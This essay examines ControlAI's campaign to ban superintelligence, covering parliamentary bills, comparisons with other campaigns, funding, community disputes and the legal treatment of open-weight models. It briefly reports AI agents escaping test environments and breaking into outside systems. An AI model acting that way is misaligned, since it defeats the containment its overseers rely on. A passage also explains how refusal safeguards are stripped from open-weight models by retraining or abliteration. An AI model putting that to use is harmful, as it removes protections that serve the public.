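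Events made the subject more urgent than any briefing could. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from its secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other incidents followed. On 7 September the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that agents had taken consequential actions that their operators had not intended. He added that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months from late 2024 until the spring, and that the most recent models were well ahead of this trend.

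Sobel introduced his bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new law. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support it. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing" for it. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that 15 of the signatories were former ministers. Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, also signed.

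The letter, which ControlAI published, is better evidence of support for a ban than the statement, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill to prohibit superintelligence and did so after the government's position was public. Several of the best-known signatories, including McDonnell, Butler, Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, had already signed the statement. If most of the others had too, a large majority of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster were willing to move from regulation to prohibition when it asked them. The five stages seem to work as ControlAI intended, at least for this group.

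Nobody can say how much of this was due to the briefings. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control, and the summer's incidents would have alarmed some politicians anyway. But when they became alarmed, ControlAI had a bill ready and an MP to introduce it, which an organisation that had started work in August could not have managed.

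### What happened to the bill

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading in the Commons on 13 November, when MPs debate a bill's principles and decide whether it should proceed. It almost certainly did not pass that stage. There is no public report of a debate or vote that day, and six days later a local newspaper described a different debate as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. That description would have been false if MPs had just debated a ban on superintelligence.

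Most such bills end this way. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays for them, and it seldom reaches bills far down the list before the afternoon deadline. After that, a single MP can stop a bill by calling "Object". Westminster Brief's *Business without Debate* shows MPs doing this to one bill after another on a Friday in July 2025. One was the Climate and Nature Bill, whose campaigners have the support of 192 MPs. MPs put off its debate until May 2026. If Parliament never printed Sobel's bill, MPs could not have given it a second reading even without an objection.

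On Thursday 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and another of ControlAI's signatories, led the debate that the newspaper described. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced it for the evening of 26 October, so it must have been postponed. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, expected it later on the day the article was published and called it the first such debate. It was the first only in the main chamber, since MPs had held one in Westminster Hall the previous December.

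In October Lake planned to ask for restrictions on "superintelligent AI". By November, according to Davies, he planned to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", along with binding rules for the most powerful systems and British leadership at the G20. The new phrase is vaguer and probably easier to agree with. Backbenchers choose the subjects of these debates, and the government does not have to act on what is said in them.

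Ministers have moved closer to discussing superintelligence but have not accepted the campaign's call to prohibit it. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government wanted to lead on regulating AI but could not agree how far the rules should go. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI" (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had sent him the day before. The letter warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

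This is the automated research that ControlAI wants to outlaw. But Liam Byrne, the MP who asked about it, traced many of the prime minister's principles to a report his committee had published two weeks earlier, so ControlAI was at most one influence among several.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author tried to find out whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a good result. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and political setting. For each they looked at how many supporters it had recruited, how long this took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with.

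| Campaign | What it wanted | Supporters counted | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
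| Conservative Environment Network | Support for broad environmental principles | 80, after a peak above 130 | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | An end to net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | No outside staff |
| Results UK | Action on global poverty | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | A pledge from councillors | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
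| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledges from voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown |

They conclude that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. This is reasonable on the raw totals, since ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, while Zero Hour, which they consider its closest equivalent, gained about 45.

ControlAI's advantage over Zero Hour disappears if only MPs are counted. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour, with fewer staff, recruited 192 in five and a half years, also about 35 a year. The People's Pledge recruited 87 in its one year, and the Big Ask averaged nearly 120 a year. MPs matter most for changing the law, because the Commons can usually override the Lords. ControlAI has done unusually well with peers, who have no constituents to answer to and perhaps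 more time for unfamiliar subjects.

lgonza also reports that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. The calculation seems to be wrong. It implies a total of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the Commons and Lords, but the 125 signatories include 32 from elsewhere. Adding the members of the devolved legislatures to the total brings the share down to about 7.4%.

The best argument in ControlAI's favour is that its subject was new. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and most of the public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. A campaign that must first explain its subject should progress more slowly, and ControlAI did not. But lgonza also treats ControlAI's request as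 new, although the governing party's manifesto already included binding regulation of the most powerful AI. ControlAI would have faced a much harder test if it had asked for a ban from the start.

The assessment is not independent, because its authors have ties to ControlAI through Torchbearer Community. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this and ask for criticism. They chose the campaigns and judged how demanding each request was without an outside check, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money.

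Even an impartial count of signatures would not show whether a campaign had changed the law. The Big Ask had the support of 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, and the government introduced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign launched. Zero Hour has had the support of 192 MPs, but its bill has made no progress. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election, when many of its members lost their seats. ControlAI has supporters in several parties, which protects it against a similar collapse, but it still has to get a government to act.

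### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with very small teams. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held several hearings on superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, Miotti testified to it in March 2026, and Leahy spoke to a Senate committee in April. ControlAI has also begun a Canadian campaign that asks directly for a prohibition of superintelligence. It had approached that request gradually in Britain, but had evidently become confident enough to start with it in Canada.

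In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices, also in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees. The 18 members make up about 3% of the 535 voting members of Congress. Staff cannot vote, but they often decide what members read. Amadori, who helped write ControlAI's budget plan, says the organization is now setting up groups of volunteers around the country to meet their own representatives.

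ControlAI also briefs lawmakers in Germany, but on a smaller scale. It says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the four countries, and the British, Canadian and American figures account for most of them. That would leave a few dozen Germans at most, although the figures come from slightly different dates and some lawmakers may have attended more than one British meeting.

### Fifty million dollars a year

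In their April 2026 appeal, Miotti and colleagues estimated that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI "a concrete chance" of winning an international prohibition within the next few years. They put that chance at 10% in the title of their forum post, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. One reader complained that the plan didn't explain why another of its estimates was 30% and not 3% or 0.3%, and that the only support for the 10% figure was a footnote admitting that the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". Another replied that people on the forum gave their gut feelings as percentages all the time. Few of those estimates, however, are used to support a request for $50 million a year.

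Miotti has given better reasons to think more money would help. His lobbyists started with no political connections and little experience, so he expects to be able to hire more like them. New employees can use briefings that their colleagues have improved every week. He also expects each lawmaker who signs to make the next one easier to persuade, and supporters in one country to help ControlAI gain access in another.

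The figures support his last point. The British advisers averaged about three meetings each per month, while the employee in Canada, who could tell people that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed, met about 11 lawmakers a month. There is less sign of compounding within Britain, where ControlAI gained more than eight signatories a month in its first year and at most five a month between December 2025 and May 2026. The advisers were also working on debates and an amendment, and the most sympathetic lawmakers had probably signed by then, which would happen sooner with a larger team.

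ControlAI would also face better-funded opponents. Miotti says Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. A political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $125 million to spend against candidates who favour regulating AI. ControlAI's proposed annual budget is less than half of either sum. Miotti expects AI companies to lobby harder whatever ControlAI does, and says his estimate allows for this.

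A commenter on another forum disagreed with the plan, citing "mistake vs conflict theory". According to mistake theory, governments make bad policy because they are badly informed, while conflict theory holds that it happens because powerful people want different things. ControlAI's method relies mainly on mistake theory. Its success with backbenchers suggests that many of them had not heard the argument, as Leahy had always said.

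Ministers are harder to lobby. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, they recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others who favour the technology, and roughly one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. Many people have therefore explained AI to ministers, but few had any reason to mention extinction.

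## Objections from others who fear AI extinction

Ministers seldom heard about extinction from the AI industry, and Alfour thinks the people who feared it most did not tell them either. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) accused AI safety organisations of spending a decade finding reasons not to mention extinction to lawmakers. He published the essay on 21 February on LessWrong, a forum where many readers share his fear. Several of them thought he was unfair, and some brought up his own side's past.

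### Alfour's charge

Before ControlAI began the Direct Institutional Plan, policy experts warned Alfour that politicians could not safely discuss extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some advised him to stick to current issues. By February 2026, 112 British lawmakers had supported ControlAI's campaign, and Alfour concludes that the experts were wrong.

He describes lobbying as four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. ControlAI skips persuasion because lawmakers already care about staying alive. In his view, other organisations worry so much about persuasion, and therefore about looking respectable, that they never inform anyone.

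Alfour uses the name "Spectre" for whatever keeps giving these organisations something else to do. An investor who fears extinction can fund Anthropic, a programmer can join an AI company's safety team, and a policy specialist can work at a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction. Alfour accepts that people can defend each choice, but he objects to the pattern, which he blames on fear, a taste for over-clever plans and close ties to AI companies.

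His evidence is mostly personal. He names none of the experts, and he recalls donors asking why they shouldn't fund something less problematic than ControlAI. In the comments he gave an example that anyone can check, a UK AI Security Institute report on AI trends that does not mention extinction. But the institute is part of the government and has reasons for caution that an independent charity lacks.

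Miotti and colleagues gave better examples in their April appeal, though these concern companies. Sam Altman once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator later asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman talked about employment and did not correct the senator. Anthropic's head of growth said that the company adjusts its communications to sound softer. Alfour is probably right about reticence in the industry, but he has given much less evidence of it at the charities and think tanks.

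The campaign also benefits partly from the people Alfour criticises. The evidence he shares most often with lawmakers is the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, which a safety organisation wrote and the heads of the leading AI companies signed. An earlier critic told Leahy that his job would be far harder if those companies belonged to people who called the danger science fiction. Alfour replies that the statement is getting old and that its signatories have since become less explicit.

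He also tried to answer his critics in advance. If readers' first instinct was to object that signing a statement isn't regulation, he asked them to consider why. He called the question fair but did not answer it. Treating the objection as a symptom makes his argument hard to refute, but no more likely to be true.

### The deepfakes campaign

In the comments, Alfour wrote that anyone who believes in extinction risk and works in AI policy should make that belief abundantly clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that ControlAI itself had not behaved so well when it campaigned against deepfakes in 2024.

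ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) defined deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos that are made without the subject's consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real, excluding satire, memes and parody. It called deepfakes a growing threat to society and reported that sexual deepfakes increased by more than 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023.

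ControlAI wanted governments to ban deepfakes at every stage of production and distribution. Making or spreading one would be a crime, and victims could sue for damages. Both the people who used the technology and the companies that provided it would be liable. ControlAI cited polls in which 86% of people in Britain and 74% to 82% in France, Italy and Spain supported a ban.

Habryka thought that the campaign page greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, with cherry-picked statistics and hardly any argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down. He said that without the risk of extinction, the harm from deepfakes would not come close to justifying substantial regulation of AI.

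Alfour answered that the page was for the general public and that the full argument was in a separate policy report. Deepfakes make fraud and identity theft much easier, and people use them to make pornography of others without their consent, which most people find abhorrent. Making a deepfake takes only one photograph or a ten-second recording, so even people who post little online are vulnerable. Alfour invited Habryka to make the case against regulation and complained that Habryka had not done so during the campaign.

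Habryka has a point about the statistics. An increase of 3,000% means 31 times as much fraud, but the original amount could have been very small. His larger claim, that the campaign exaggerated the harm, depends on how much weight one gives to fraud and sexual humiliation. The problem looked real by early 2026, when British MPs were complaining that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, undressed women in pictures.

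People who did not want to slow AI also supported such laws. In February 2024, the technology news site Verdict reported that more than 300 experts had signed an open letter on deepfakes with the same title as ControlAI's statement. One of them was the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity.

This shows that someone could sincerely want the ban, but not that ControlAI's leaders wanted it for that reason. Alfour defended the importance of the subject and did not say whether slowing AI had been part of the purpose. His essay does give another motive for ControlAI's early campaigns, "to get things going funding-wise". In its policy work, the campaign also noted that making developers liable fitted a wider argument for regulating AI as a technology and not only its uses, so it was fairly open about the wider aim. The leaders' continued support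 for a law on deepfakes is also evidence that they were sincere. They probably had several motives.

Alfour's own standard is harder for the campaign to meet. The statement ControlAI asked British legislators to endorse was about harm from deepfakes and did not mention extinction. Alfour says ControlAI also talked about extinction at the time, but he partly admits the fault by writing that the organisation knows the Spectre "from the inside".

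### Miotti's list and a misquotation

In a later discussion, ControlAI's leadership was accused of having been "quite consistently deceptive" and of "strategic conflation" over existential risk. Miotti called Habryka's comments there the latest in years of vague accusations and asked for sources. He also listed the times he, Leahy and Alfour had spoken publicly about extinction since 2023, and pointed out that more than 130 lawmakers supported campaigns that explicitly mentioned it.

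The list disproves any claim that they hid what they believed. It is less useful as a defence of the deepfakes campaign, because it has no entries between a debate in October 2023 and *The Compendium* in October 2024, the year in which ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes. Miotti offered only a few examples, so he may have left some out. But Habryka objected that, on deepfakes, ControlAI gave the public one reason for a law while having another, and speeches made in other years cannot answer that objection.

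Another critic had made more specific charges in 2023, when ControlAI was campaigning against the companies' scaling policies. ControlAI's account on X displayed a picture of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had actually put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Whatever ControlAI's motive, its version was misleading, because it gave only the top of his range and changed a catastrophe into extinction.

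The same critic objected to ControlAI's claim that Anthropic could drop its safety commitments if it thought a competitor was about to win the race. Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments and explaining the decision publicly. ControlAI was wrong to make this sound like ordinary commercial rivalry, but it had some basis for saying that the company would decide for itself, since Anthropic had to consult governments but did not need their permission. The critic thought the people at Conjecture had good intentions and objected only to their rhetoric.

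ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* says that ControlAI spearheaded a global coalition called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. But Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says that the institute launched the campaign in February 2024, with ControlAI among the supporters. Both may have done a lot of the work, so outsiders should not give ControlAI sole credit.

### Evaluations or a moratorium

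The longest argument under the essay was with a commenter called David, who was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes. He thought that winning support for the AI Security Institute and for better evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, might do more good than demanding an international moratorium. He also thought technical researchers might catch an AI system misbehaving "red-handed". But he said that nobody yet knew which approach would work better, and that Alfour needed strong evidence before accusing everyone who chose differently of moral failure.

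David found the evidence weak. By his count only 35 of the 112 supporters were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons. He picked five of them at random and looked up what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. The others had said nothing, or had talked about deepfakes or the effect of data centres on the climate. That month 33 MPs signed a motion calling for restrictions on chatbots, so David concluded it was not very hard to get 35 to sign something critical of AI.

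Alfour replied that the essay was not an impact report and that David had overlooked two debates in the House of Lords. David apologised for forgetting the debates but was not much impressed, since the Lords debate several subjects every working day. Alfour also accused David of failures of "basic reading comprehension", and another commenter reminded Alfour that David and Habryka were his allies. The executive director of CeSIA, a French organisation that does similar work, found the debates impressive.

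ControlAI's earlier campaign on deepfakes supports David's suspicion that signatures are fairly easy to get. ControlAI says that 64 British legislators endorsed its deepfake policy. It recruited them within about half a year, slightly faster than it later gained supporters on superintelligence. The same figures also support Alfour against the experts who warned him, because mentioning extinction evidently did not deter many legislators.

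They also cast doubt on part of the comparison with other British campaigns. lgonza credits ControlAI with starting from "zero contacts" in December 2024. The new advisers may have known nobody in Parliament, but their employer had dozens of supporters there from a campaign that had ended months before. At least one of those supporters, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, later signed the statement on superintelligence.

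Since February ControlAI has produced better evidence. David had doubted that any MP would count an AI takeover among their five main political concerns. Sobel's bill, Lake's debate and the September letter to Burnham suggest that a few now might. But the government has refused to back a ban. Another commenter had predicted something like this, writing that attention and information may be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but that a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money will require persuasion. Alfour answered that his goal was a series of increasingly difficult public political actions. The September letter was one of these, though passing a law would be far harder.

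David's preferred approach has also had some results. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. The warning that Burnham read out to MPs in November came from the AI Security Institute. One commenter thought the two kinds of work depended on each other, because campaigners can tell politicians what researchers have tried and how it failed. Without the research, the commenter argued, companies could say that nobody had yet looked for a solution.

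Alfour has a harsher view of evaluations. In a 2025 exchange about METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, he argued that evaluators make people too confident that a model is safe if they fail to bring out everything it can do, and that if they succeed, they have found ways to make it more capable and have done the companies' work in public. He had spent time on this problem and thought better prompts and supporting software could get far more out of existing models than most people realised.

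Evaluations can give false reassurance, and they will not stop anyone from building superintelligence on their own. But evaluators can publish a result without publishing the method, and ControlAI's own draft law would be unworkable without people who can measure a model's skills.

Alfour also argues that the more safety researchers are willing to work for AI companies, the less a company has to offer them, whether in pay or in real concessions on safety. He cites 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that proudly reports how many of the people it advised now work at DeepMind and Anthropic. The argument is economically plausible, but it does not apply to people at universities or independent institutes, whom his essay also accuses.

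### Whether the warnings could backfire

One commenter on ControlAI's funding appeal feared that the campaign might make things worse by succeeding in informing politicians. Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI, and the founders of Anthropic all worried about extinction. Governments that learned how powerful AI could become might also race to build it, for military use and social control.

A defender of the plan replied in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* that entrepreneurs and researchers had only carried on as before, starting companies and doing research. The defender added that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. Another supporter argued that only a global ban would make humanity safe and that no plan for one could work without mass awareness, so campaigners had to spread awareness whatever the side effects. That reasoning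 fails if awareness is more likely to start a race than to produce a ban.

The campaigners believe that governments can react in this way, since Leahy accuses Anthropic of frightening Washington into a race with China. Their own message differs because they tell politicians that nobody could control the weapon. But a politician who believes only that it would be powerful has a reason to build it. ControlAI insists on talking only about extinction, which is probably the best protection against this reaction, but it cannot determine what politicians conclude from a meeting.

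### Conjecture's own record

Alfour blames the Spectre partly on people whose interests are tied to AI companies, yet he co-founded one. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, he expected AI to speed up technological progress until his experience with GPT-3 made him fear a catastrophe. He met Leahy through EleutherAI.

In June 2023 anonymous critics published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs: Conjecture* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought Conjecture's research was poor and that the company had grown too quickly before getting good results. They accused it of misrepresenting itself to outsiders, and they saw no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. By then Conjecture was moving from the research they mostly criticised to Cognitive Emulation. It could answer the concern about profit by pointing to its founders' control of the board, which protected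 the company from its investors but left everyone else relying on the founders' judgement.

Selling AI products did not in itself contradict Leahy's March 2023 call for a pause. The pause would have applied only to models more powerful than the best at the time, and Conjecture had promised not to build those.

Conjecture had a potential conflict of interest. It was trying to develop AI that stays within known limits, and *A Narrow Path* would have made such limits a legal requirement for everyone. If the research had succeeded and the plan had become law, the company would have had a head start in a market that its own leaders had helped to design. Leahy would surely have pointed this out if Anthropic had been in the same position. There is no sign that Conjecture profited from the arrangement, and it is unlikely to do so now that it is closing.

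Conjecture's founders also once argued, much as the companies they now oppose did, that people who cared about safety should build advanced models in order to understand them. Conjecture differed in promising to stay behind the frontier. Anthropic also held back at first, then built some of the most capable models in the world. Conjecture never had the money to build such models, so its record cannot show whether its founders would have kept their promise if they could have.

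## The dispute over open weights

Leahy and Black helped EleutherAI release its language models to anyone who wanted them before they promised to keep Conjecture behind the frontier. Leahy now works for the campaign, which asks governments to decide who may build powerful AI. A government can inspect a company's data centre, but it can do little about a model that thousands of people have already copied.

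The argument over such releases intensified in the summer of 2026. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and said it would publish the weights on 27 July, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On 24 July NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others released an open letter in favour of open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Scott (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) traces a flurry of manifestos that summer to two shocks, Kimi K3 and the news that OpenAI and Anthropic models, which both companies keep on their own servers, had broken into outside systems during tests.

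### The case against publishing weights

Developers cannot take back model weights once they release them. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter, concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, says the publisher cannot revoke a download, limit how heavily someone uses the model, or restore a safeguard that a user has removed.

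The safeguards in an open-weight model are easy to remove. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away with a small set of examples. Another method, abliteration, needs no retraining. The user compares the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it answers, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and deletes it from the weights. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, counts thousands of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed.

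Open weights also weaken regulators' control. Under ControlAI's 2025 licensing terms, the developer of a very large model must explain how it would shut the model down. The developer can switch off its own servers, but not a copy on somebody's computer in another country. A regulator who took the requirement literally could not let a developer with a training licence publish the weights.

Published models can also bring more people into the race that Leahy, Alfour and colleagues describe in *The Compendium*. A newcomer can start from a finished model without paying to train one, and may later get better results from it than its developer did. In February 2025 researchers published s1, a set of 1,000 worked examples, and used it to train an ordinary open model from the previous autumn to reason at length before answering. A safety test at the model's release would have missed what it could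 do after this training.

The first three points hold for any published model, including harmless ones, so they show only that a mistake would be permanent. How bad it would be depends on the model. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, applies the argument to AGI, arguing that once AGI is widely available, its guardrails are effectively gone, whether its makers published it or somebody stole it.

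The possibility of theft matters to the campaign because it means secrecy offers no lasting protection either. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence whether it is open or closed, and expects either kind to kill everyone. Its leaders therefore have less reason than the closed AI companies to treat open weights as a separate problem. Publication matters to them mainly because it gives more people a route to superintelligence and makes a ban harder to enforce.

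### What Leahy expects from open source

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute in November 2024 that a big company would most likely build AGI first, by combining a gigantic training run with ordinary software that lets the model act as an agent. But he would not have been surprised if it came from the open-source world. He argued that companies take fewer risks as they grow, while thousands of independent programmers try strange ideas. He was fairly sure there are undiscovered algorithms ten to a million times more efficient than deep learning, the method behind today's models, and he expected a poor graduate student or an open-source project to find them.

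Meta had published the weights of its Llama 3 models that year, and Leahy thought the world was already "past the event horizon". He said a dedicated group of hackers with Llama 3, a few gaming graphics cards and a lot of luck could perhaps build AGI. He knew of no law of nature that would stop human-level AI from running on a laptop. He also said some open-source work had surprised him, but he would not tell his interviewer, Gus Docker, which work he meant because he did not want to draw attention to it, so nobody can check the claim.

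If he is right about Llama 3, his alarm is more justified, but the case for his remedies is weaker. No law can recall those models, and limits on large training runs would not stop a few people with gaming hardware from doing what he described. There is no public sign that anyone has done it in the two years since, although he said it was unlikely.

Docker's guess has proved less accurate. He doubted that open models would reach the cutting edge because he expected Meta's investors to tire of paying for ever larger training runs, but he did not account for Chinese companies.

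### Why Leahy changed his mind

Leahy had misgivings about open release before EleutherAI existed. In 2019 he planned to publish his copy of GPT-2, then decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and in AI safety. He did not consider GPT-2 especially dangerous, but he wrote in an essay called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that somebody would one day build a system that was, and that researchers needed to agree on norms of caution before then.

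In 2021, Connor Leahy defended releasing large language models in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, on EleutherAI's website. He wrote that researchers outside the rich companies needed these models to study their safety. He also thought OpenAI had done nearly all the damage by publishing its GPT-3 paper, because any well-funded group could then build a copy of the model. By 2022 he was running Conjecture, which kept its research private unless it had a reason to share it.

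He did not bring up EleutherAI when he discussed open source with the Future of Life Institute, so readers have to infer his reasons for changing position from statements he made at different times. The simplest account is that his principle stayed much the same and his estimate of the danger rose. In 2019 he feared setting a bad precedent. In 2021 he thought a GPT-3 copy would add little to what others could already do, and by 2024 he thought a published model might be enough to build AGI. Defenders of open weights still use his 2021 argument, often against restrictions he supports.

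### All open models or only the powerful ones

None of the campaign's legal texts forbids open weights as such, but they draw the line in very different places. EleutherAI's own GPT-J is a good test. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens:

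6 × (6 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^11) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

GPT-J's training compute was 14 times the lower threshold in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty. Under that treaty, the volunteers would have had to convince a regulator before training GPT-J that it posed an acceptably low risk of extinction, which nobody knew how to do. They would not have needed a training licence under ControlAI's 2025 threshold, which is about 700 times GPT-J's training compute.

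By the same rule, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, also under the 2025 threshold. ControlAI's licensing scheme would therefore not have covered a model that Leahy, a few months earlier, had described as possibly sufficient for AGI. ControlAI's red lines would still have applied, but the one against AI that improves AI binds the people who use a model for that purpose, and nobody knows who they are once the weights are published.

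### A British group that publishes a model

ControlAI's draft bill for the UK doesn't mention open weights. A court would have to apply the bill's general offences to them if, for example, a volunteer collective like the early EleutherAI trained a general-purpose model in London and put the weights online.

Most of the volunteers' legal risk comes from training the model. If they set out to make it better at one of the four precursor skills, such as hacking, they commit the main, intentional offence whether or not they publish it. Without that aim, they must still take the precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes. Publishing the model afterwards does not make it more capable, so it is not that offence unless the volunteers publish in order to help somebody build superintelligence.

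Recklessness is a bigger worry for them. The court would presume a substantial risk even if their activities were merely "materially connected with" an improvement in a precursor skill. If a stranger downloaded the model and trained it to break into networks, that would improve a precursor skill, and a prosecutor could argue that the upload was connected with the improvement. The collective's defence would then depend on the court finding that a reasonable group would also have published the model. The collective could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable, because thousands of stripped models are already online.

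The draft counts an unincorporated association as a person, so the state could prosecute the collective as well as each volunteer who took part. A company that keeps its weights private would be able to defend itself against the same charge more easily, because it can monitor its customers and cut them off.

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web project Drupal, would divide responsibility differently. In *Responsibility follows control*, he argues that a model's developer should answer for training and release, the maker of a product for the permissions it gives the model, and a user for deliberate misuse. The draft is partly consistent with this, since the user who trained the model to hack is guilty of the main offence. But its test of connection could also make the publisher responsible for the user's choices.

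The draft's remedies would work better against a closed company. A suspension notice could make the collective take down its download page. If a court convicted the collective, it might order it to forfeit the weights and "any copy, derivative, or backup", provided they came from work on a superintelligence system. Read literally, that includes versions belonging to British hospitals or universities that had done nothing wrong. The order would not apply to copies abroad.

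The Home Secretary could try to prevent the problem by adding model weights to the list of precursor resources, which initially contains only compute. A resource must be measurable and an essential input to work that contributes to superintelligence, and weights might just about qualify. The change would stand unless either House of Parliament objected. Hosting sites designated by the Home Secretary would then have to record everyone they supplied with weights, but people could still pass copies to one another.

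### A British user and a foreign publisher

Suppose a British software company downloads Kimi K3. It may run the model unchanged, even if the model is good at hacking, because the draft forbids operating a system only when it amounts to superintelligence. The company may also train the model further, for example on insurance claims, as long as it takes the prescribed precautions. These include filtering the training data, but the company can't filter the data Moonshot already used to train the model.

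The rules on precursor skills mostly cover improvements to a model, not the skills it already has when a company downloads it. A British laboratory could therefore commit a crime by training a model that was worse at hacking than one another British company had legally downloaded. The Home Secretary could use an emergency direction against that company if the downloaded model came close to threatening national security, but would first have to know that the company was running it.

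The company's legal position is uncertain if it removes the model's refusals. An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's "capacity". One expert might reasonably say that the model could already hack, so removing the refusals added no capacity. Another could say that a system that always refuses has no usable capacity until someone removes the refusals. Since deliberate improvement carries a possible life sentence, ControlAI ought to settle the question in the text.

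Moonshot itself would not be liable, because a Chinese company that trains a model in China and uploads it to an American website does nothing in Britain. A foreigner can commit an offence by causing or materially influencing work in the UK, but the draft's examples are decisions such as approving a project, funding it or choosing its technical aims, and publishing a file for the whole world is none of these. But Moonshot could be liable if it paid a London laboratory to make K3 better at hacking.

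On its own, the draft would probably make British groups reluctant to publish powerful models while leaving British users free to download Chinese ones. ControlAI's answer to this is a treaty, which the Home Secretary would have to seek.

The American act is harder on publishers. Developers of advanced AI would need the new department's approval before any public release, and the sponsors' first definition of superintelligence included systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. That wording could matter a great deal for open models, because anyone can modify them. If it is in the introduced text, a developer would have to show both that its model was below the forbidden level and that nobody could easily modify it to reach that level.

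### The replies of 2023

The first serious replies came in 2023, when ControlAI had barely started, and were mostly addressed to other people. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) to oppose a proposal by AI researchers to license frontier models. He argued that such rules would restrict the best AI to a few companies. He also argued that if people got all their information through a secret model, its owner could shape their beliefs and censor whatever it liked.

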